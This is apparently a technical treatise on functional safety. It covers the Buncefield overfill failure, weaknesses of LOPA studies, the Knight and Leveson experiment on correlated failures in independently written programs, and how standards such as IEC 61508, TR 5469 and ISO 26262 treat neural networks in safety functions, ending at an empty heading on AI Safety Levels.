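Even an alert supervisor could not have stopped the flow directly. The screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. A supervisor could only have telephoned another terminal or used a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

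### The test lever and the missing padlock

The high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. A weight hung from the switch into the tank. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet would move and trigger the alarm and shutdown.

A lever on the switch allowed technicians to test the circuit without overfilling the tank. It had three positions:

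| Lever position | Effect on a high-level switch |
|---|---|
| Raised | Triggers the alarm circuit, as a test |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

Customers could also install the switch to detect a low level, and the lever's lowered position let them test it in that use. This position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, technicians could leave the lever down, or it could fall by itself.

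The supplier, TAV Engineering, knew that companies used its switches at hazardous sites, but it did not tell buyers that the padlock was essential or ask what this switch was for. Motherwell, which installed the switch in July 2004, did not get the necessary information from TAV. Its staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off and could not warn the site that it was needed. The site's staff did not know that the lever needed a padlock after each test. The site's safety report required a management-of-change review when staff replaced critical equipment, but they did not do one for the switch.

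The periodic tests could not reveal this problem. A technician who raised the lever would hear the alarm and conclude that the switch worked, but the dangerous fault could arise afterwards, when the technician let go. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from moving below the horizontal. The pin is better than a warning in the manual because it does not depend on three companies passing on the same information.

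The site had also used tanks without a working switch before. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 had failed, but they kept using the tank until the new switch arrived on 1 July. Those 12 weeks alone give the switch an average failure probability of 0.23 for the year, which is too high for any SIL. Another busy petrol tank had no high-level switch for at least nine months.

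### The containment walls

Each tank stood inside a *bund*, a wall meant to hold any fuel that escaped. A designer would have relied on the bund to keep liquids out of the ground, but it cannot prevent an explosion of this kind because the vapour spreads beyond it.

Several bunds failed in the fire. Their joints lacked waterstops, the strips that keep concrete joints watertight, and the sealant was not fire-resistant. Walls also leaked or broke where pipes passed through them. Fuel, water and firefighting foam flowed off the site and polluted the groundwater.

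According to the depot's safety report, the bunds met industry codes. Staff had seen leaks in one bund, but nobody had repaired the leaks or investigated their cause. The risk assessments did not cover a fire in more than one tank. A bund wall that holds a cold spill but leaks in a fire is not an independent layer against a burning spill, because the fire can disable it.

### One contractor and one set of managers

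A LOPA table would list the gauge and the switch in separate columns. They had separate sensors, but the same contractor, Motherwell, maintained the gauge and installed the switch. Auditors had stressed in 2004 that contractors needed competent oversight, but the site did little in response. It assessed contractors on personal protection at work, not on technical ability.

Faults in each device also increased the site's reliance on the other. Managers did not consider the two problems together, although one supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. Staff from the oil company Total ran the site for Hertfordshire Oil Storage, Total's joint venture with Chevron. The joint venture's board met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report. Auditors checked whether procedures existed but not whether anyone followed them.

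Wayne Vernon, an HSE inspector who worked on the investigation, reports in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025) examining a similar switch on one of the same company's surviving tanks and finding no padlock there either. Another company, on the other side of a fence, had padlocked all of its switches. One extra switch is a small sample, but it suggests that the fault came from how the company ran its site and could have affected many tanks at once, and that TAV's poor instructions were only part of the explanation.

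The court fined Total £2.6 million and Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1.45 million. TAV and Motherwell were each liable for £1,000.

### An independent overfill function

The board that investigated the accident published *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* in 2007. The main recommendation, according to a summary by UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, was that sites like Buncefield should fit a high-integrity system that prevents overfilling automatically and is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A joint task group of regulators and industry proposed that companies use LOPA to determine the system's SIL.

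The British government's response, *The Buncefield Investigation*, lists control of fuel transfer among HSE's priorities, so that the receiving site can stop a delivery in an emergency. In Germany, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, an expert commission recommended overfill protection with either redundancy or self-monitoring. The commission's criteria effectively ruled out mechanical devices like the one at Buncefield.

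### Fifteen analyses of similar tanks

In *The Buncefield (U.K.) Fire and Explosion*, Gowland (2009) reports that HSE asked 15 similar facilities for protection analyses. In 2009 HSE published a review of 15 LOPA studies, and it examined seven of them in detail. Most of the studies concerned petrol arriving by ship or pipeline, and consultants had carried out most of them.

All 15 studies relied on figures from IEC 61511 without sufficient justification, although the standard offers them only as suggested ranges. Many also failed to show that their safeguards were independent, often because two safeguards appeared to share a level sensor or a logic controller. Only one study tested how much its result depended on an assumption.

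Some analysts divided a human task into steps and multiplied the error probabilities as if the steps were independent. Company D, for example, considered the possibility that a ship might deliver too much petrol:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Ship deliveries per year | 4 |
| The ship carries more than its documents state | 0.01 |
| An outside inspector misses this | 0.001 |
| The control room operator does not notice the rising level | 0.75 |
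| An operator at the tank does not notice either | 0.001 |
| The excess goes into this particular tank | 1/9 |

The product is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or once in 300 million years, before counting any alarm or shutdown. Both operators relied on the same gauge, so if it stuck, as at Buncefield, it could mislead them both.

Other studies credited measures that did not exist or did not qualify. Company B's analysts estimated that staff would fail to detect an overflow only 1.9% of the time, but that estimate assumed gas detectors that the company had not yet installed. Without them, the estimate was 75%. Company G claimed a tenfold risk reduction for staff training and emergency procedures, neither of which normally counts as a separate factor in LOPA.

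The results varied greatly. The table compares three studies of petrol tanks. A "cause" is an error or fault that would lead to an overflow if no safeguard stopped it.

| Study | Transfers per year | Causes per year | One cause in | Probability of ignition | Probability that someone is nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | 192 | 11.8 | 16 transfers | 0.09 | 1 |
| Company D | 24 | 0.0019 | 12,500 transfers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
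| Company E | 960 | 0.57 | 1,700 transfers | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The sites differed in equipment and procedures, but probably not by enough to explain the nearly 800-fold difference per transfer between Companies B and D. Company E took its ignition probability from offshore blowout data, which are a poor guide to whether a vapour cloud drifting across an industrial area will ignite.

Correcting the errors could change the required SIL. In Company B's study, the new function needed a PFDavg of 0.0026, in the SIL 2 range. With more realistic values for the safeguards and conditional modifiers, HSE calculated 0.000125, in the SIL 3 range. But the reviewers concluded only that the tank needed at least SIL 2, because the study might have overestimated the likelihood of human error.

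### Is the method to blame?

Defenders of LOPA can argue that the method is sound and these analysts applied it badly. Many of the errors violated existing rules, and the reviewers could find them because the studies listed each assumption separately. Despite the errors, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or improved overfill protection function with a SIL, which HSE considered a good outcome.

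But the outcome was sometimes good because people went beyond what the calculation required. Company D's figures indicated SIL 1, but its consultants recommended SIL 2. Company F's study found no need for further protection, but the company later chose a SIL 2 function.

In December 2009 an industry and regulatory group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, with an appendix of more than 40 pages on applying LOPA to tank overflow. Regulators then asked the 50 British sites with relevant tanks for studies based on this guidance. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, found better supporting evidence in some of these studies, but many of the same errors as in earlier ones.

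In one study, two operators checked the level in a tank, and the analysts gave each an error probability of 0.001. They multiplied these to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would make an error, although people who work together often make related mistakes. Another engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them. If specialists keep making the same mistakes despite detailed guidance, the method is probably part of the problem.

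More seriously, even a flawless LOPA could have given false assurance at Buncefield. The switch had its own sensor and responded when technicians tested it, so an analyst could have followed every rule and still given it full credit. HSE's reviewers would not have found the missing padlock either, because they accepted the companies' descriptions as accurate and had no other knowledge of the sites.

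LOPA is therefore better suited to choosing safeguards than to showing that they work. Consistent with this, the investigation board recommended that petrol tanks have an independent overfill function regardless, and that LOPA be used to help determine its SIL.

Chambers and Pearson prefer to estimate a gauge's reliability from the site's own history, which helps only if staff record the faults. An analyst who relied on Buncefield's defect log would have missed all 14 times the gauge stuck.

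## Twenty-seven programs written to one specification: diversity and the reliability of software

The logic unit in the separator's shutdown function runs software, which cannot corrode or seize. The software's failures are all systematic, so it has no failure rate that engineers can multiply by a test interval, as they do with the valve's. They also learn nothing new by repeating last year's test on an unchanged program.

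Software failures are still unpredictable, because nobody knows which demands will come. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), a program's probability of failure on demand is the total probability of all the demands it handles wrongly. If a program fails on only one kind of demand, and that kind accounts for one demand in 2,000 at a plant, its probability of failure on demand is 0.0005. At a plant where that kind of demand is ten times as common, the same program's probability of failure on demand is 0.005.

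Developers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so later corrections improve reliability less and less. In a 1984 analysis of large IBM systems, a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

A second copy of the program helps only with failures that depend on the computer's exact state. Tandem computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and the pair survived 82% of software failures.

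*N-version programming* is an attempt to solve this problem. Several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

### A million tests of 27 programs

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

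The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision. The researchers compared these with the results of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and even the worst program failed on less than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together:

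| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To find out how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson started from the failure rates of the individual programs, p₁ to p₂₇. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

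They calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, in a similar way. The probability that at least two fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would give about 126 inputs in a million on which this happens, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was ten times as high, 100.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

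Some pairs of programs were extremely dependent. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably have had no failures in common. For the Virginia program, this corresponds to a beta factor of 1. The students at the two universities were 3,000 miles apart, so contact between them cannot explain the shared failures.

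A majority vote among three of the programs still failed less often than a single program, at an average rate of 0.00004, which is about 18 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640 times. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

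### The mistakes behind the joint failures

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

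Similar mistakes did not always lead to joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail at least 71 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Programs could also fail together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code, if the same unusual input triggered both. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these faults in more detail.

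Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and in a questionnaire the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts they had found hardest. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

The specification probably did not cause the dependence between the programs' failures, since the researchers had corrected the document after problems in an earlier experiment. In industry, where many faults come from the specification, the dependence could be even stronger. If the specification gives the wrong pressure limit, every program that follows it will use that limit.

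### Critics of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the process casual and the 200 tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics also thought the task too small for real diversity, because its specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left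 its programmers less room to differ.

The UCLA researchers reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs. But they did not publish how often the programs failed on the same input, and the cosine example shows that the number of identical faults is a poor guide to that.

A stronger criticism is that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They argued that a system that cannot produce an answer has failed too. This is true for an aircraft that needs continuous control, but a railway signal can turn red when its programs disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs in this way near Gothenburg. For such systems, the experiment may overstate the danger.

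A second experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, provides better evidence than either side's arguments. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The programs had an average failure rate of 0.006, while groups of three had a rate of 0.0002, which is 30 times lower. In all of these experiments, students wrote small programs, so the size of the improvement may differ in industry.

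### Easy and hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all programmers who would write a program that fails on it. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the input. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, is the failure probability of a randomly chosen program. For two programs,

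probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in practice.

Suppose 99% of demands are so easy that every program handles them correctly. On the remaining 1%, one program in ten fails. A single program then has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. The probability that a demand is hard and both programs in a pair fail on it is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The second program therefore reduces the failure probability by a factor of ten, not the factor of 1,000 implied by multiplying 0.001 by 0.001.

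The programs in this example fail independently on any given demand. They fail together because a failure of the first program shows that the demand is hard, which raises the second program's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1.

Adding more programs helps less than expected for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on one input in 5,000. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 100, but if failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures. More programs can even do harm, because if 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on it.

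### Giving teams different methods

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. An input that is hard with one method may be easier with another.

Suppose half of the hard demands in the example above involve geometry and half involve timing. With method A, 18% of programs fail on the geometry demands and 2% on the timing demands. With method B, the percentages are reversed. A single program still has a failure probability of 0.001 with either method.

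| Pair of programs | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|---|
| Both written with method A | 0.000164 | 6 times |
| One with each method | 0.000036 | 28 times |
| Independent failures | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |

In theory, diverse programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If method A eliminated all timing failures and method B all geometry failures, the two programs would never fail together. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers cannot justify assuming this for a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one only in a contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors.

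Designers also rarely know which demands each method makes harder. If the second method produces much less reliable programs overall, a pair with one program from each method can be less reliable than a pair written with the better method.

Aircraft manufacturers disagree about whether diverse software is worthwhile. Airbus uses it in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separate teams would have had to restrict their communication with system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. In an experiment conducted to commercial standards, a second program prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused.

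Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheaper to write. If the same model writes every version, the versions will probably share many weaknesses, and models from different companies can also make the same mistakes.

### Do the prescribed techniques deliver the SIL?

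Ladkin objects that nobody has shown a link between any development technique that IEC 61508 prescribes and a particular level of software quality, let alone for all the techniques and all four SILs. Even if a technique did reliably improve software, there would be no reason for the limit of that improvement to coincide with a power of ten.

Developers have data on errors in code, but these do not convert into failure rates. John McDermid, a specialist in software safety, told Ladkin that typical safety-critical code contains about one error per 1,000 lines. The British company Praxis achieved one per 25,000 lines with formal methods. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the program with the most faults had seven and failed 883 times, while another with three faults failed 9,656 times. Since developers can rarely predict what an error will do, Ladkin assumes that any error could cause a dangerous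 failure, and on that assumption even the best code falls far short of SIL 3.

Felix Redmill, another safety engineer, pointed out that engineers set the SIL before they design the system, while the British ALARP duty continues during the design and may require more than the SIL does. When Ladkin wrote in 2008, the literature contained no example of this, and HSE generally accepted compliance with IEC 61508 as sufficient.

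The best argument for prescribing development techniques is that careful development probably improves software, as Ladkin accepts, while direct measurement is often impossible. Some software has also proved very reliable in use. Littlewood and colleagues cite control and monitoring systems with an estimated 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in functions that could affect safety, although such records do not show which techniques were responsible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, with the caveat that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

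Ladkin would prefer to let developers choose their techniques and make them prove the result. That seems better where proof is possible. Otherwise, prescribed techniques are a sensible precaution, but an engineer should not treat "SIL 3 software" as software with a measured failure probability below 0.001.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, the probability that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a program passes 3/p tests in a row, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p. The same rule applies to failures per hour, with hours of operation instead of tests. The table shows how many tests or hours without failure a developer needs to claim the upper limit of each SIL.

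| SIL | Upper limit per demand | Failure-free demands | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

For 99% confidence, the developer needs about 50% more tests, or 4,600 for a failure probability of 0.001. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original target was 0.0001, but the British regulator accepted 0.001 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

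If the program fails during the test, the developer can correct the fault, but the correction may introduce a new one. The cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as new and start counting again from zero.

Developers can feasibly simulate thousands of demands on a shutdown system, but not thousands of years of continuous operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached this conclusion with different statistical methods. Ladkin puts the practical limit of testing at about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the least demanding end of SIL 1. A developer could conclude from a feasible test that a program achieves 10⁻⁶ only if there were already very good reasons to believe it.

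Diversity would offer a way around this limit only if the developer could show that the programs fail independently. The developer could then test two programs 3,000 times each, claim a failure probability of 0.001 for both, and multiply to get 0.000001. Testing the pair directly to that level would take 3 million demands. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. The developer would have to observe how rarely the two programs fail together, which takes as much testing as the multiplication was supposed to save.

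These figures also assume that the tests are *representative*, meaning that each kind of demand occurs as often in the tests as in real use. Suppose a program always fails when two sensors give conflicting readings, which happens in 1% of real demands but only 0.01% of tests. The program has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and the developer would then claim a failure probability below 0.001. The true probability is 0.01, ten times the claimed limit. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal the fault, but they would still underestimate how often it causes failures in real use.

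For a reactor, a representative demand is a sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and engineers have to estimate how often each sequence will occur. These estimates are even harder to make if someone is trying to defeat the safeguard, because an attacker who finds one input that works can use it repeatedly.

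## Machine learning inside a safety function: what the engineering standards allow

A mobile robot in a warehouse films its surroundings with several cameras. A neural network estimates the distance to everything in the images, and conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view. If a person is too close, the software stops the motors. This chain of cameras, computer and brake is a safety instrumented function, like the one on the separator tank, but the network learned from example images how to turn pixels into distances, rather than following rules that someone wrote. Can such a function have a SIL?

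### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

Braband and Schäbe quote the entry "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" from the 2010 edition's table of software techniques, which marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer can still use such a technique by justifying it to the assessor. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, and Braband and Schäbe argue that a network that performs the safety function itself is a different case. The wording is therefore narrower than Lundteigen's statement that the edition does not permit artificial intelligence.

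The bigger obstacle is a set of properties that the standard requires of safety software in general. Lundteigen lists four that are hard to achieve with AI:

| Property | Difficulty for the robot's network |
|---|---|
| Correct specification | The training images take the place of an explicit specification |
| Freedom from design faults | Reviewers cannot check the network as they would check written code |
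| Simplicity | Engineers cannot understand the network well enough to verify it fully |
| Predictable behaviour | The network may fail on situations missing from its training data |

The requirement "detect every person" does not specify whether the images must include somebody in a wheelchair or somebody crouching behind a pallet. Existing standards for safety sensors avoid part of this problem by defining detection through measurements, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a given tolerance. Developers can test a neural network against this kind of requirement too.

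Correcting a network is also harder than correcting a program. In conventional software, each hazard usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test separately. But if developers add images of wheelchair users to a network's training data, retraining can change how the network responds to everyone else, so they have to test the whole network again, including on hazards they had already dealt with.

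### Usage levels and technology classes

*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, gives guidance on using AI in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it as an Indian standard (BIS, 2024). The report first classifies AI by its role. All the examples in the table except the first are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
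|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The network whose output stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A diagnostic that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Only a development tool, for a function that can decide automatically | AI that helps write the braking software |
| B2 | Only a development tool, for a function that cannot decide automatically | AI that helps write the lens diagnostic |
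| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that determines how often the robot meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program that counts parcels |

The second classification concerns how well engineers can assure the technology. They can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no adequate methods are known. Combining the two classifications gives the following scheme:

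| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional methods | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme covers only AI that has finished learning before it goes into service. A network that keeps learning in operation is acceptable only at level D, because its behaviour can drift from what the engineers tested.

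Different parts of one system can belong to different classes. The libraries and compiled code that run a neural network can be class I, while the network is usually class II or III. BIS's text puts the robot's network at level A1 and in class II. Its developers can, for example, define a correct output for each input, measure errors per pixel, per image and per sequence, and decide in advance when they have tested enough. Class II means that such methods exist, but the developers still have to show that the robot achieves its SIL.

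### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes, which it calls "software technology classes" and defines in Part 4. The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. The standard would therefore no longer exclude the robot's network in principle, but the network's developers would have to meet the requirements of both documents.

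A note in the draft allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including class III. This could cause confusion, because a processor suitable for SIL 3 can run a network that fails to detect people. The draft of Part 1 does not include class III software in its scope, whereas IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, names all three classes. Voting on both parts closed in November 2026, and the published edition may resolve the difference.

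TS 22440 is at an earlier stage of development. According to BSI, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional technology that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. It also considers how security threats can affect safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the specification it relies on for class II is complete.

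CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716, addresses AI and machine learning, but its changes are mostly editorial.

### Does AI need a SIL?

Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the hazard analysis should treat a control system as a black box. The required SIL depends on what happens when the system fails and on what other protection exists. A self-driving car or a nursing robot that gives patients medicine therefore needs a SIL, whatever technology it uses. An assistance system normally does not need one if a human can always override it.

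Showing that a network achieves the SIL is harder. IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic, but Braband and Schäbe propose treating a network's errors as random and reserving part of the permitted failure probability for them. At SIL 1, where the limit is 0.1, they allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the network.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. To illustrate the robot's problem with the same method, suppose its network gives each object a score, and the robot brakes if the score is above a threshold. If the scores for people follow a normal distribution, a threshold 1.96 standard deviations below their average misses 2.5% of people.

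The developers do not know the true average and standard deviation, so they estimate both from a sample and use pessimistic values. Each value still has a small probability γ of being too optimistic. With α as the calculated probability of missing a person, the AI's share of the failure probability is

α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

For SIL 2, every number in this equation has to be ten times smaller, so the threshold must be about 2.8 standard deviations below the average. The calculation then depends heavily on whether the scores follow a normal distribution. If 1% of the people in the warehouse use wheelchairs and the network never detects them, the probability of missing a person rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0125, which exceeds the SIL 2 limit even with perfect hardware.

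Braband and Schäbe recognise this problem and say that developers would have to justify the assumed distribution. They illustrate the problem with four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The sets have almost the same summary statistics but look very different when plotted. Braband and Schäbe also warn that one misclassified training example can indicate that the system will misclassify many similar cases.

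Treating errors as random does not make them independent. A network that misses people in one image out of ten on average may miss someone in a dark coat in front of a dark shelf ten times in a row, because the person looks much the same in every image.

The proposal is useful because it makes developers state how often the network may fail. However, they still need representative tests, and the limits on what testing can prove about conventional software also apply to the network. Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid this extensive assessment. One is to use AI only where its failures cannot cause serious harm. The other is to add a simple conventional system that has the required SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary.

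### A conventional guard for a learned controller

In this second design, the neural network drives the robot, and a separate conventional function prevents collisions. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a safety controller stops the robot if the object is too close. The scanner does not need to recognise people, because the robot stops for any object.

Suppose the company tolerates one collision in 1,000 years. If it assumes that the network drives towards somebody only once in ten years, the guard may fail on one demand in 100. With yearly proof tests, the guard may then have 0.02 dangerous failures per year, or one in 50 years.

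But this calculation relies on the network rarely making a mistake. If an update makes the network drive the robot towards people every day, almost every dangerous failure of the guard will lead to a collision before the next test. The robot would then hit somebody about once in 50 years, 20 times as often as the company tolerates.

The company can avoid this by requiring the guard to fail dangerously at most once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. The robot then meets the target however often the network makes a mistake, so nobody has to estimate the network's reliability. But the guard's dangerous failure rate must be 20 times lower than before.

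This works only if the guard can handle anything the network might do. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that takes 0.3 seconds to react and decelerates at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.2 metres to stop. At twice that speed, it needs 3.9 metres. The guard must therefore measure or limit the speed itself, and the scanner must cover every direction in which the robot can move. The network must also not be able to change the guard's settings.

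The guard moves the network from usage level A1 to level C rather than D, because the network still affects how often the guard has to act. TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for class III AI at level C, even with a guard. A company could argue that its network belongs at level D if the guard is fully separate and can handle any number of demands. That seems reasonable, but the assessor would have to agree that the network cannot affect the safety function in any other way.

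### Safe states and cheap checks

A guard needs a safe state that it can always reach in time. For the warehouse robot, the safe state is usually to stand still. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 65 metres to stop, even with hard braking and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Once stopped, it is a hazard if it is in the fast lane of a motorway. Pulling over would be safer, but the car has to find a free path to the side of the road, which may require another learned component.

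The guard also needs a way to check for danger, such as measuring a distance, that is much simpler than the network's task. If the guard has to decide whether an object on the road is a child or a plastic bag, its developers face the same problem as the developers of the original network.

A check can also be too simple. BIS warns that strict limits may leave a learned controller doing little more than following them. For example, a robot that stops 1.2 metres from every object cannot pick up a shelf. The company could switch the check off near shelves, but it would need another way to protect anyone standing there.

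TR 5469 also allows a second AI to monitor the first, but developers have to justify why the two are sufficiently independent. Using different teams, training data and sensors for each can help. Two networks trained on the same images may miss the same people, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Monitoring the network's confidence is not enough, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

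A human supervisor can also make things worse. In one of the report's examples, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### Dividing a car's highest integrity level

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Manufacturers can divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements in three ways:

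| First element | Second element |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | Ordinary quality management |
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |

The first option closely resembles the guard design. Developers can build a learned controller under ordinary quality management if a conventional guard meets the full ASIL D requirement. Manufacturers often cannot build such a guard for driving on public roads, so the third option may look attractive. For example, a camera with a neural network and a radar system could each meet ASIL B.

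As in railway signalling, each element must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. If the car brakes only when the camera and the radar both detect a pedestrian, a failure of either one prevents braking, so the manufacturer cannot divide the requirement between them. Each must be able to trigger the brakes alone, but the car will then also brake for false alarms from either, which could cause rear-end collisions.

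Dividing the requirement allows the manufacturer to develop each element less rigorously. It does not relax the ASIL D target for random hardware failures, and the manufacturer must still integrate and test the combined system to ASIL D. The camera's network must still meet ASIL B, which presents the same difficulties with specification and testing as the warehouse robot.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, provides guidance on using machine learning in the safety functions of road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and on ISO 21448, which covers harm from the limits of a system that is working as designed, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, control the quality of the training data, and present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. PAS 8800 has no general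 formula for converting a network's measured error rate into an ASIL.

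## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels compared with safety integrity levels

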